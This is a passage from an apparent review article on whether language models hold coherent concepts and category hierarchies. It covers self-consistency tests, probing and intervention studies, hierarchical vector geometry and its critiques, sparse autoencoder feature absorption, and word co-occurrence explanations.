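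The benchmark includes no animals or everyday objects, so it doesn't directly test taxonomies or distinguishing features. A similar test for apes would first check that a model defined them as primates without tails, then have it pick out the apes from descriptions of unfamiliar animals.

### Models that reject their own examples

A model that misuses a concept may have a stable misconception, like the person who gives the middle line of a haiku eight syllables, or it may treat the concept differently on different occasions. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities with a measure they call incoherence.

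The researchers asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts, for a total of 2,880 texts. In a separate query, they asked each model whether each text it had written was an example of the concept. A model might offer "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme and then deny that the pair is one. Incoherence is the share of these mismatched answers, doubled so that random guessing scores 1. The average was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time.

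Like the consistency checks on sandals, shoes and footwear, this measure needs no answer key, but it can't detect a consistent mistake. A model that always wrote haikus with eight syllables in the middle line, and always accepted them, would have an incoherence of zero.

The researchers then developed a more general procedure that also doesn't need humans to grade the new answers. It starts with a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. If the model answers correctly, it writes and answers five new questions about the same concept, then grades each answer in a separate query. The model also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error and grades that, so a model that marked every answer correct would do no better than guessing. The potemkin rate was 0.62, again doubled, so 31% of the grades were not what they should have been.

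The researchers call this a lower bound on how often potemkins occur. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection was wrong, but the procedure misses the error if the model approves a wrong answer. In their example, one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly called the two people third cousins, then rejected that answer when grading it.

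The table shows how often each model contradicted itself in the two procedures, with the doubling removed.

| Model | Misjudged its own examples | Misgraded its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 41% |
| o1-mini | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 6% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
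| o3-mini | 1% | 33% |

The two procedures rank the models in substantially different orders, so they probably do not both measure how firmly a model holds its concepts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet misjudged their own examples most often but were better than average at grading their own answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely misjudged its examples but was the worst at grading.

One possible reason is that grading depends on a model's general tendency to approve or criticise. A model that approved everything would misgrade 50% of the answers, which is close to Gemini's 43%. The researchers do not report results for the original and altered answers separately, so readers cannot tell whether the models missed planted errors or rejected good answers.

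More recent models also show such tendencies. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, 4,618 definitions from an international standard, along with a false version of each. They made the false versions by deleting a phrase, such as "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter, or by replacing words with related ones. All five models did much better at spotting the false versions than at accepting the correct ones. The researchers had expected them to accept nearly all of the correct definitions, since the standard was probably in the models' training data. Most of the models looked for faults and sometimes invented them, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed a problem and accepted the definition anyway. A model that rejects its own answer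 may therefore be finding fault out of habit, without having a different concept.

The results also give limited support to Mancoridis and colleagues' claim that failures on their benchmark reflect incoherent concepts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest errors in the generation task (23%), although it misjudged nearly a third of its own examples. Across models, the self-contradiction rate on these concepts was 11%, well below the benchmark's error rates. Many of the benchmark errors probably came from stable misconceptions, or from task conditions that had little to do with the concepts.

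### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the 32-concept benchmark on models from late 2025 or 2026, so its error rates describe models that are now well out of date. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) comes closest, with a test of self-consistency. The test covers ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 491 concepts from exams and from professional questions in fields such as medicine and finance.

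In two of their tests, a model writes a valid or an invalid example of a concept and then judges it. They correct the rate of agreement for chance, as SNEAK does for its utility score, so guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. For a yes-or-no question, the corrected score is 1 minus the incoherence measure. The average score was 0.89 for valid examples and 0.67 for invalid ones, equivalent to incoherence of 0.11 and 0.33. These average 0.22, the same as the 2025 result. The two studies tested different concepts and both included GPT-4o, so the match does not mean that models stopped improving.

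Individual models varied widely. GPT-5 misjudged about 2% of its valid examples and 5% of its invalid ones, GPT-5.2 misjudged 7% and about 16%, and Mistral Large misjudged 18% and 72%. Each percentage rests on at most a few dozen answers, so the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 could be chance, but Mistral Large's 72% is too high to be chance. Either it tends to approve whatever it reads, or it often wrote a valid example when the prompt asked for an invalid one.

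Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared each model's consistency with how many mistakes it repeated from a collection of medical errors that models had made and doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these errors, even after the researchers accounted for performance on ordinary benchmarks. The comparison covered only ten models, so the pattern may not hold generally, but it illustrates why self-consistency and accuracy need separate tests, since a model can have a stable concept of a medical emergency that leads it to give the same wrong advice every time.

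*CORE* (2025) looked more directly at the gap between stating and applying knowledge by examining mathematics exercises that GPT-4o had failed because of conceptual errors. In most cases, GPT-4o could correctly state the concept the exercise required, such as the rational root theorem, which lists the possible fractional solutions of certain equations. Since the sample contained only failures, it does not show how often GPT-4o applied a concept successfully.

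*KLEAR* (2026) put the necessary knowledge in the prompt, so models did not need to have memorised it. It tested eight models on Korean questions that varied in how much the model had to do with that knowledge. Supplying the knowledge brought seven of the eight models to at least 83% accuracy on moderately demanding questions. On more demanding questions, accuracy ranged from 63% to 94%, and it rose by a further 3 to 15 points when the prompt also explained how the knowledge applied. Some of the remaining errors therefore came from failing to apply knowledge that was in the prompt. But the best model got 94% of the demanding questions right without the explanation, so a large gap between having knowledge and using it is not inevitable in a language model.

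## Category hierarchies in the internal states of models

A model's internal states, like its prompt, can contain information that the model doesn't use. Researchers who look for category hierarchies in those states therefore have to show both that the information is there and that the model uses it.

### Reading a hidden state and changing it

Researchers usually train a probe to check whether a model's hidden states contain information about a category. A simple probe for birds multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the state as "bird" if the total is high enough. This total is the dot product of the hidden state and the weights. The weights define a direction in the model's internal space, and the dot product measures how far the hidden state lies along it.

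A probe's high score on its training examples means little. Each hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so for a few hundred words there will almost always be weights that separate any two groups perfectly, even groups drawn at random. The probe therefore has to work on words it was not trained on. Even then, it may only be detecting something that goes along with being a bird, such as appearing in sentences about nests. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a more general version of this objection, which is that any system that predicts text efficiently has to contain quantities that vary with things in the world, so finding one that varies with birds does not show that the system represents birds.

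An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. If v_bird and v_mammal are the directions for the two categories, researchers can replace the hidden state h for "robin" with

h + β (v_mammal − v_bird)

where β sets the size of the change, and let the model continue from there. If "A robin is a" now leads to "mammal", the directions affect the answer. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might use the same information in a form that adding vectors does not alter. A success can also be shallow. A large enough push towards the word "mammal" would change this answer even if it changed nothing else the model would write about robins.

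### A parent's vector plus a refinement

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out how a model would have to arrange its vectors to represent a hierarchy. They studied the last step of the computation, in which the model compares the final hidden state h with a list of numbers g for each token in its vocabulary. The larger the dot product, the more probable the token. For any two words that are single tokens:

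log [P(dog) / P(parrot)] = h · (g_dog − g_parrot)

Suppose the vector v_animal stands for being an animal. Adding it to h should make animal words more probable relative to other words, but it should not favour dogs over parrots, because both are animals. The addition changes the log ratio of the dog and parrot probabilities by v_animal · (g_dog − g_parrot). This dot product must therefore be zero, which means the direction from parrots to dogs is perpendicular to v_animal. The same goes for the direction from birds to mammals.

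From this requirement, Park and colleagues prove that a category's vector, if it has the right length, is its parent's vector plus a perpendicular part:

v_mammal = v_animal + r, where v_animal · r = 0

The refinement r separates mammals from other animals. With made-up numbers, the arrangement looks like this in two dimensions:

```
 refinement
   2 |                  o  mammal (3, 2)
     |                  |
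     |                  |
   0 +------------------o  animal (3, 0)
     |                  |
     |                  |
  -2 |                  o  bird (3, -2)
```

The mammal and bird vectors share a horizontal part, the animal vector, and differ only in the vertical part. If "dog" lies at the mammal point and "parrot" at the bird point, adding the animal vector changes the log ratio between them by 3 × (3 − 3) + 0 × (2 + 2) = 0. It raises the log ratio between "dog" and a plant word at (0, 0) by 9. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so each level can add another perpendicular refinement, such as the one that separates dogs from other mammals.

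In this ideal arrangement, "penguin" is exactly as much a bird as "robin" is, so typicality would have no effect along these directions. Park and colleagues expect some scatter in real models, because training is unlikely to find an exact solution.

The researchers tested the theory mainly on Google's Gemma 2B, with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet. They fitted each category's vector to 70% of its words and measured how far the other 30% lay along it, on a scale where members should score 1 and unrelated words 0. For most noun categories, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words' scores dropped to about 0. The vectors therefore capture something that the members of a category share, including members not used in the fitting.

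The researchers also calculated the effect of adding the difference between two general categories to a hidden state. The table gives the average change in the log ratio between words from each pair of categories.

| Vector added | Change between the general categories | Change between two more specific categories |
|---|---|---|
| From plant to animal | 5.13 | −0.06 (mammal and reptile) |
| From fluid to solid | 9.83 | 0.38 (crystal and food) |
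| From scientist to contestant | 14.42 | −0.15 (athlete and player) |

A change of 5.13 makes animal words about 170 times as probable relative to plant words. The average balance between mammal and reptile words hardly changes, as the theory predicts, but the balance between individual pairs does. The standard deviation for mammals and reptiles is 1.22, so the probability ratio of a particular mammal word to a particular reptile word will often change by a factor of about three in either direction.

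These changes follow from the dot products alone and are the same for every hidden state, so the researchers did not need to run the model on any text. The figures describe how the model's vocabulary is arranged, but they do not show that the model moves its hidden states along these directions when it processes text about animals.

### How easily right angles arise

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that right angles like these would appear even if a model had learned nothing about categories. They ran Park and colleagues' code on five nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated things, and got similar right angles. They also got similar right angles after replacing the model's word vectors with random numbers.

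One reason is that random directions in a space with many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For random directions in n dimensions, it averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions, so a typical cosine is about 0.02, which puts the angle within about two degrees of a right angle. Park and colleagues also whiten the vectors before measuring them, rescaling the space so that words vary equally in every direction. This brings the words' vectors even closer to perpendicular.

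The critique illustrates the problem with a vocabulary of six letters, a to f, whose vectors are exactly perpendicular and have a length of 1. Somebody declares that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that a is a kind of blegg called a "lant". By Park and colleagues' definition, the blegg vector is the average of its three members, and the lant vector is just a. (The critique uses the sum of the members, but the calculation works only with the average.) The dot product of the blegg vector and the refinement is:

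(a + b + c)/3 · [a − (a + b + c)/3] = 1/3 − 3/9 = 0

The refinement is exactly perpendicular to the parent, even though both categories are arbitrary. This happens because a is on both lists, just as every mammal word is also on the list of animal words.

Park and colleagues added controls to their paper in reply to *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, an earlier version of the critique. In one control, they replaced each category's parent with a randomly chosen category, and the right angle disappeared, so the number of dimensions alone cannot explain their result. If the vectors for "mammal" and "scientist" are perpendicular and equally long, subtracting "scientist" from "mammal" gives a vector at 135 degrees to "scientist". The angle is 90 degrees only if the child's vector contains the parent's.

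The overlap between lists is a more serious problem. Park and colleagues shuffled the word vectors but kept the lists, so that "mammal" might contain "sandwich" and "running", and "animal" would contain both too. The right angles remained. They then chose a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so that some words in the mammal sample were missing from the animal sample. The average cosine moved to about −0.2 with the shuffled vectors but stayed close to 0 with the real ones.

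This control answers part of the critique. Mammal words that are missing from the animal sample still resemble the animal words in it, so the animal vector fits them too. The right angles are weak evidence of a hierarchy, because arbitrary lists can produce them. But training must have given mammal words something in common with other animal words. The similarities between sibling categories support this. In the trained model, the vectors for mammals and birds are fairly similar, in line with their closeness in WordNet, but shuffling makes sibling vectors nearly perpendicular.

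The critique also covers sets of siblings, such as mammals, birds, reptiles and fish, which Park and colleagues represent as the corners of a solid shape. Golechha and colleagues found such shapes for their nonsense categories too, because a random point in a high-dimensional space almost never falls between the others. A reader who repeated this with random words from Gemma's vocabulary also got corners, but they lay closer to the centre than the corners for animals. Again, the shape is unremarkable, but real categories seem to stand out more than random ones.

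The two groups also disagree about opposites. The critique found the words for joy spread around zero on the axis for sadness, not on the negative side as one might expect. Park and colleagues replied that the plot left out the vector for joy. When they calculated it, its cosine with the vector for sadness was 0.22, so the two were slightly similar. They argue that some contexts make both words more likely, so the vectors need not point in opposite directions. Even so, subtracting sadness would not make a model's text more joyful.

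Words in a category can be similar for reasons other than a shared concept, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the hierarchical geometry to the statistics of text. Park and colleagues' method also covers only the final layer and single-token words. Researchers have to examine earlier layers to find out whether a model uses a hierarchy while it processes a name such as "Babe Ruth".

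### Maps from child to parent

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied these earlier layers in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For example, Japan is part of Eastern Asia, which is part of Asia, and Lionel Messi is a soccer player, which is a kind of athlete.

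Of the five hierarchies, the one for organisms, which uses biological classes and orders, is most like the taxonomies in WordNet. Its results therefore bear most directly on whether models represent taxonomies. In the hierarchy of places, Japan is a part of Asia, not a kind of Asia, and the hierarchies of people and organisations start from individuals, such as Messi and Toyota.

The researchers first gave each model a multiple-choice test with five solved examples, and kept a child-parent pair only if the model chose the correct parent. At the lowest level, this left 389 of 461 organisms for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 1,959 of 4,464 research topics. The results therefore show how a model stores the category knowledge it has, but don't measure how much it has.

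For each kind of hierarchy and each level, Sakata and colleagues looked for a linear map that turns the hidden state of a child into that of its parent:

o ≈ W s + b

In Llama 3.1 8B, s is the hidden state at the last token of the child's name in layer 12 (of 32), and o is the average hidden state of the parent's name in layer 21. To estimate W, the researchers measured how small changes in s affect o and averaged the results over eight examples. The steps from city to country and from country to region have separate maps.

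The researchers then inverted the map so that it went from parent to child. In a one-dimensional example, if the map were o = 2s + 1, where s is the child's position and o is the parent's, a parent at 7 would correspond to a child at 3. The inverted map turns the hidden state for "Japan" into a concept vector for "part of Japan", which points to where Japanese cities should lie. To classify Osaka, the researchers took the dot product of its hidden state with the concept vector for each possible parent and chose the parent with the highest result.

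Running the map backwards also allowed a demanding test, in which the researchers trained the maps for places on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. An ordinary probe trained to recognise French and German cities would have no category for Japanese ones. The map can produce a vector for Japan because it has learned how to get from a city to its country, rather than a list of countries.

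Sakata and colleagues tested the intervention on prompts such as "Paris is part of". In every layer, they subtracted the vector for "part of France" from the hidden state of "Paris" and added the vector for "part of Germany". The intervention succeeded if "Germany" became more probable than "France". The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, alongside those of a simpler method that represents each parent by the average hidden state of its children.

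| Hierarchy | Correct parent (map) | Successful interventions (map) | Correct parent (average) | Successful interventions (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

The map did better than the average on every measure. It also beat a standard linear classifier, even though the classifier was trained on some of the test data. The averages resemble the prototypes of prototype theory, and their poor results suggest that the members of a category share a lot that is unrelated to their parent.

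The figures average over the levels of each hierarchy, and some levels are easy to guess. The organisms belong to only six classes, for example, so a score of 0.72 includes some lucky guesses. However, the model had already answered all these questions correctly, so a wrong parent is probably due to an error in the map rather than the model.

The map for the lowest level, for example, correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans, the order that includes whales, but the next map placed it among the fish instead of the mammals. The vector for fish may also have picked up living in the sea, which cetaceans share with fish. The model had chosen the right answer in the multiple-choice test, so a researcher with only the map would have mistaken this for a gap in the model's taxonomy.

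The interventions worked on some famous names and failed on others. They made the model treat the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player, but could not make it treat the basketball player LeBron James as a tennis player. Perhaps the model associates James with basketball so strongly, and in so many ways, that changing one direction is not enough.

A successful intervention shows only that the model outputs a different parent's name. If the model now represented Paris as part of Germany, it should also predict that Parisians speak German. Sakata and colleagues did not test such consequences. They also changed every layer, including the last ones, so some interventions may have worked by directly making the word "Germany" more likely.

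### Reading and use come apart

Results from the other models show most clearly why reading information from a hidden state is not enough to show that the model uses it. On organisms that all four models had classified correctly, the maps found the right parent 90% of the time in Llama 3.2 3B and 80% in Qwen3 14B, but the interventions worked 65% of the time in the Llama model and only 12% in the Qwen model. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind Qwen3 14B's answers may not be linear. If so, it could use a hierarchy as much as the Llama model does, in a form that this method misses.

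A similar gap appeared when the researchers trained a map on one hierarchy and tested it on another. The maps often stayed fairly accurate, so one trained on places could still help find the parents of organisms. But far fewer interventions succeeded, and for some pairs of hierarchies almost none did. The directions that influence the answer are therefore largely specific to a subject. They take up a small part of the available space, since results were best with about 150 to 250 dimensions out of several thousand.

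This counts against the simplest account of an abstract hierarchy, in which a model applies one general relation, "is a kind of", to everything. It fits a more limited abstraction better. The map from city to country carries over from Europe to Asia, so it is more general than stored facts about European cities, but it is of little use for changing the model's answers about animals.

Sakata and colleagues argue that the different hierarchies nonetheless have a similar shape. They compared how the concept vectors in each hierarchy join into clusters and loops as more distant neighbours are connected. The average difference between two hierarchies was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchy and nouns taken from sources such as film reviews. Some of this gap could come from processing, because they passed the hierarchies through the reversed maps and scaled every vector to the same length,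 but took the nouns straight from the hidden states.

Surface association could also explain part of the success with unseen branches. "Osaka" occurs far more often with "Japan" than with "Kenya", so a map trained on European cities could do well on Asian ones if it had learned to find the country most closely associated with each city. *Latent Taxonomies* and similar studies avoid such existing associations by training models on invented words.

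### General and specific features

Probes and maps find only what researchers look for. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Bolik and colleagues used in their study of typicality, looks for directions without being told which concepts to expect. It is useful because a model can represent more concepts than it has numbers in a hidden state, by letting their directions overlap slightly. The autoencoder tries to separate them again in two steps:

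f = σ(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

The autoencoder first turns a hidden state a into a long list of features f, often many thousands, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. It then uses the features that remain active to build â, a copy of the hidden state. Training rewards accurate copies and penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each hidden state with only a few features. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it.

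The features that researchers find this way range from specific to general. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for transit infrastructure, which responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. The same model has a much more specific feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. To show that the model treats the bridge as a kind of transit infrastructure, researchers would need to find that the general feature is active whenever the specific one is, not just that both exist.

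Autoencoders often fail this test, though the model itself may represent the hierarchy correctly. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe two ways in which general features break up. One is feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces a general feature with several specific ones. A feature for mathematics might become one for algebra and another for geometry. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks, with no feature for punctuation in general. Chanin and colleagues consider splitting fairly harmless because researchers can still recognise the specific features.

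Feature absorption is hard to notice because a general feature seems to work but does not activate for some of the cases it should cover, where a more specific feature activates instead. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to most words beginning with S, but not to "short". The autoencoder had a separate feature for "short", which contained some of the "starts with S" direction. That component was about a fifth as strong as in the general feature, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of that direction.

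The model still used the information that "short" begins with S. Setting the "short" feature to zero affected the model's choice of first letter far more than removing any other feature did. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature. Anyone who looked only at the general feature would have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent "short" as a word beginning with S.

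When one concept always implies another, the penalty on active features leads to absorption. Chanin and colleagues showed this with artificial data containing four known features, one active in 25% of examples and the others in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, just as every robin is a bird. The autoencoder learned a "bird" feature that switched off for robins and a "robin" feature that included the bird direction.

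The autoencoder needs fewer active features if its bird feature stays off for robins. With one feature for all birds and another for robins, the two add an average of 0.30 active features per example (0.25 + 0.05). If the bird feature is off for robins, the average falls to 0.25 (0.20 + 0.05), and the autoencoder reconstructs its input just as accurately. In the drawing of Park and colleagues' geometry, keeping the animal feature on describes a mammal by two vectors, (3, 0) for "animal" and (0, 2) for the refinement. Leaving it off describes the mammal by the single vector (3, 2). *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives the same explanation, that keeping the hierarchy intact makes the description less sparse.

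Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds published by other researchers. Changing the autoencoder's size or the strength of the penalty did not eliminate it. Their tests on real models concerned spelling, but the argument applies to any hierarchy in which a concept implies its parent, as every concept in a taxonomy does. A bird feature that does not activate on "robin" is therefore very weak evidence that the model does not treat robins as birds. Absorption may also help explain why Bolik and colleagues found that shared features matched human categories slightly less well than raw hidden states did. If "robin" and "sparrow" each have a feature that has absorbed "bird", the two words may share few features even though the bird direction is present in both.

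Another problem is that retraining an autoencoder from a different random starting point recovers only a fraction of the same features, according to comparisons cited by Shani (2026) in *From Found to Designed*. Most of the features that reappear belong to a fairly small group that matters for how the model works. Shani concludes that much of the conceptual structure researchers find is particular to individual models rather than guaranteed by their design. But if researchers retrain only the autoencoder, the language model's representation of birds stays the same, even when one autoencoder has a feature for birds and the next has only features for robins, gulls and owls.

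## Whether word co-occurrence explains the hierarchy

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, published in May 2026, Nava and Wyart argue that a simple property of text, how often pairs of words appear near each other, can produce the hierarchical arrangement that Park and colleagues found in Gemma 2B. Even if they are right, concluding that the arrangement is a surface pattern and not a system of concepts would require further premises.

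### From word counts to directions

Nava and Wyart start from a regularity in English Wikipedia. On average, the closer two words are in WordNet, the more often they occur together. "Tree" and "plant", for example, co-occur more often than "tree" and "organism". To measure this, they use a relative of pointwise mutual information that ranks pairs of words in the same order:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)]

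P_ij is the share of all pairs of nearby words that consists of words i and j, and P_i P_j is the share expected by chance. M lies between −2 and 2. It is 0 when two words co-occur as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they co-occur three times as often. The normalised co-occurrence matrix is the table of M values for all pairs, with a row and a column for each word.

An eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of scores, one for each word, that the matrix only rescales. If we multiply each entry in a word's row by the score of the word it refers to and add up the results, we get the word's original score multiplied by a number called the eigenvalue, which is the same for every word. Patterns with large eigenvalues account for most of the co-occurrence in the table.

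Programs such as Word2Vec learn a list of numbers for each word, called its embedding. Earlier mathematical work showed that these numbers are approximately the word's scores on the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. This scaling spreads the words out most along the strongest patterns.

### A seven-word example

Suppose a language has only seven nouns:

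```
              organism
             /        \
        animal         plant
        /    \         /    \
     bird    fish  flower    tree
```

Suppose also that M halves with each step along the branches, so f(d) = 2^(−d) for words d steps apart. M is then 1 for a word with itself, ½ for "bird" and "animal", ¼ for "bird" and "fish", and 1/16 for "bird" and "flower".

Now give "animal", "bird" and "fish" a score of +1, "plant", "flower" and "tree" a score of −1, and "organism" a score of 0. The new scores for "animal" and "bird" are:

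animal: 1 + ½ + ½ − ¼ − ⅛ − ⅛ = 1.5

bird: 1 + ½ + ¼ − ⅛ − 1/16 − 1/16 = 1.5

"Fish" also gets 1.5, the three plant words get −1.5, and "organism" stays at 0 because it is equally far from the animal and plant words. The split between animals and plants is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.5.

The split between birds and fish has a score of +1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and 0 for everything else. The new score for "bird" is 1 − ¼, or 0.75. Every other word is as far from "bird" as from "fish", so their contributions to its score cancel and it stays at 0. The eigenvalue is therefore 0.75, the same as for the split between flowers and trees. The broad split has a larger eigenvalue because "animal" and "fish" both add to the score of "bird", whereas no other word adds to it in the split between birds and fish.

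One pattern has an even larger eigenvalue, 2.64, but it gives all seven words scores of the same sign. It partly separates general words from specific ones but does not distinguish the branches. The three remaining eigenvalues are all below 0.7.

On the three splits, the words have these coordinates:

| Word | Animal or plant | Bird or fish | Flower or tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| organism | 0 | 0 | 0 |
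| animal | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| bird | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0 |
| fish | 0.5 | −0.61 | 0 |
| plant | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| flower | −0.5 | 0 | 0.61 |
| tree | −0.5 | 0 | −0.61 |

In these three dimensions, the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector that makes it more specific, as in Park and colleagues' geometry. Here the arrangement comes only from distances in a tree and a halving rule.

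Nava and Wyart prove that the splits keep their order without halving, as long as M is positive and falls with distance. In any tree where each category has two members and all branches are equally long, the main split at a higher level then has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the main split at a lower level. They extend the proof to trees with more than two members per category. In an irregular tree, such as WordNet's, the result holds only approximately.

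### Tests on Word2Vec and Gemma

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart counted how often nouns occur near each other in Wikipedia, giving more weight to closer pairs. They kept 11,735 nouns that had one clearly dominant meaning and were single tokens in Gemma 2B. Averaged over many pairs, M fell with WordNet distance d along the curve 1.967 · e^(−1.235d). Each step therefore multiplies M by about 0.29, a steeper fall than in the example. On this curve, a parent and child co-occur about 1.8 times as often as they would by chance, and siblings about 1.2 times as often.

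They then picked up to 5,000 trees of 15 words from WordNet for each starting category. For each tree, they compared the directions that the curve predicts with the main directions in the actual word vectors. Splits at the same level have equal eigenvalues, so any mixture of them is an equally good eigenvector, and comparing directions one by one would be meaningless. The researchers instead measured how much the space spanned by the first k predicted directions overlaps with the space spanned by the first k observed ones. A score of 1 means the two spaces are identical, and random directions would score k/15 on average.

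The vectors from Word2Vec's method and the output vectors that Park and colleagues had studied in Gemma 2B both matched the predictions much better than after the researchers shuffled the words' labels. They also matched better than after a stricter shuffle, which only rearranged the 15 vectors within each tree. The stricter shuffle matters because any 15 words about living things might share a few directions, whatever their places in the tree. With trees of seven words, the number of usable starting categories rose from 21 to 144, and most but not all of these trees matched the predictions better than after the stricter shuffle.

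The success with Word2Vec is less impressive than that with Gemma. The researchers calculated the Word2Vec vectors directly from the co-occurrence matrix, so that test mainly checks whether an average curve describes individual trees well enough. Gemma's vectors come from training a large network to predict text, and nothing in that training required them to match a co-occurrence matrix.

### Right angles from a curve

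Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' main test on artificial vectors, which they built without a language model, using only the fitted curve and the distances in WordNet. The difference between a category's vector and its parent's was again nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. When they replaced the parents with random categories, the angles were clearly different.

The seven-word example shows why the angle is only close to 90 degrees. Suppose the vector for the animal category is the average of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish", using all seven dimensions. The step from that average to "bird" then makes an angle of about 93 degrees with the average. If plants are wrongly taken as the parent category of birds, the angle is about 124 degrees. Part of this difference comes from the overlap between word lists that Golechha and colleagues criticised. In their test,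 Nava and Wyart reduced the overlap by sampling words separately for each category, as Park and colleagues had done.

So the right angles are poor evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies, because vectors without one have them too. This does not show that the model has no such mechanism.

The researchers put WordNet's tree into the artificial vectors by hand, because the curve needs distances to work on, so the hierarchy did not appear from nothing. They found that word counts in text follow that tree on average, presumably because the people who wrote the text already sort animals and plants in roughly this way.

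### What the theory leaves out

The main results cover only the output vectors of one small language model. Nava and Wyart also gave single words such as "Animal" to Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and took the hidden states from the middle layer. These matched the predictions better than shuffled ones, but the match was much weaker than for the output vectors. Rodriguez and colleagues' interventions on category judgements worked best in the middle layers, so the theory explains least about the part of the model where its answers seem to form. Nava and Wyart also left out words with several common meanings, such as "bat", and did not test whether Gemma uses the geometry when it answers a question.

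A deeper limit is that distances and co-occurrence counts are symmetric. If the root of the seven-word tree were "animal" instead of "organism", organisms would become a kind of animal, but every distance would stay the same, and so would the matrix and the vectors. A model must therefore learn which category belongs to the other from something else, perhaps from phrases such as "robins and other birds", where word order matters. In the two models where Rodriguez and colleagues found directions that worked for "is a robin a bird?" but mostly failed for the reverse question, training had produced something that this theory does not cover.

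Words also co-occur for many reasons besides belonging to the same branch. Rodriguez and colleagues list opposites (hot and cold), parts (car and wheel) and things that share a theme (dog and bone), and none of these relations lets one thing inherit the other's properties. Nava and Wyart treat such departures from the average curve as noise, which is reasonable for their purposes because the noise largely cancels out over thousands of trees. But a model that has to determine whether bones inherit the properties of dogs cannot average in this way, so it needs some way to tell the relations apart.

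### Structure that survives without the pairings

A related theory shows how word co-occurrence can give a model more than a record of which words go together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski, Nava, Wyart and colleagues, 2026) examines the months of the year. In language models, the vectors for the months form a circle in calendar order, and the same circle appears in vectors calculated from word counts.

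The researchers then deleted the entries for every pair of months from the co-occurrence matrix, so nothing in it directly linked January to February. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because how often they occur with other words depends on the season. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of such seasonal words was enough to recover the order. Using the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not recover it.

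Karkada and colleagues explain this by a hidden variable, the time of year t, that affects many words at once:

P(i | t) = P(i) · [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

Here tᵢ is the time of year when word i is most common, and g is a curve that is highest at zero and falls on either side. Two words with similar peaks tend to occur together and with the same other words. The eigenvalues of the seasonal pattern grow with the number of seasonal words, but only 144 entries (12 × 12) are deleted, so the deletion has little effect when there are enough seasonal words.

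The embedding also has to be small for this to work. If it had as many dimensions as there are words, it could reproduce every entry of the matrix, including the gaps. The researchers used 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, which leaves room only for patterns that many words share.

None of these studies applied the same deletion to a taxonomy, but the reasoning should still apply. If passages about birds mention nests, beaks and feathers more often than other passages do, "robin" and "bird" will have similar neighbouring words even if no sentence contains both. A model that had never read that a robin is a bird could then place robins among birds without relying on a memorised statement or a direct link between the two words.

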